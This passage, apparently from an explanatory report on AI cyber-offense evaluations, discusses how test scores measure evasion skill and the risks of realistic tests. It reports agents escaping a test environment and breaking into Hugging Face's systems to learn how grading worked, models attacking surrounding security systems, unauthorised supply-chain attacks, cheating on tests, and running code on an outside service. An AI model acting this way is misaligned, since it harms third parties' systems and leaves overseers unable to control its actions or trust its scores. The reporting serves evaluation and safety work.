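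More realistic tests may have the most headroom left. Irregular's tests cover three groups of skills separately, and by September Astra succeeded every time at finding and exploiting flaws and at simulated network attacks. In the third group, evading detection, average success was 53% for GPT-5.3-Codex, 54% for GPT-5.5, 56% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 52% for Astra. Either evasion has hardly improved in seven months or these challenges cannot detect the improvement. Most ranges have no defenders to evade, so their scores don't measure the skill in which models seem to be weakest.

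More realistic tests are also more dangerous to run. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers. Evaluators therefore have to protect the grading system as well as the network, and to assume that a model told to hack may attack any system that keeps it from a good score. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and ran its later ExploitGym tests offline, which is safer but removes the internet access a real attacker would have. OpenAI also turned the hardest ExploitGym tasks into a test of whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56%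 of runs, and Astra in none.

AISI's results for Astra are less reassuring. The institute reported on 28 September that, in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. It had also reported unsanctioned behaviour by an agent during one of its routine cyber tests. In an earlier set of tests, GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to cheat in 12% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 15%. On one impossible task, GPT-5.6 Sol ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert. On 1 October, AISI described the changes it had made to secure its tests and the work that remained.
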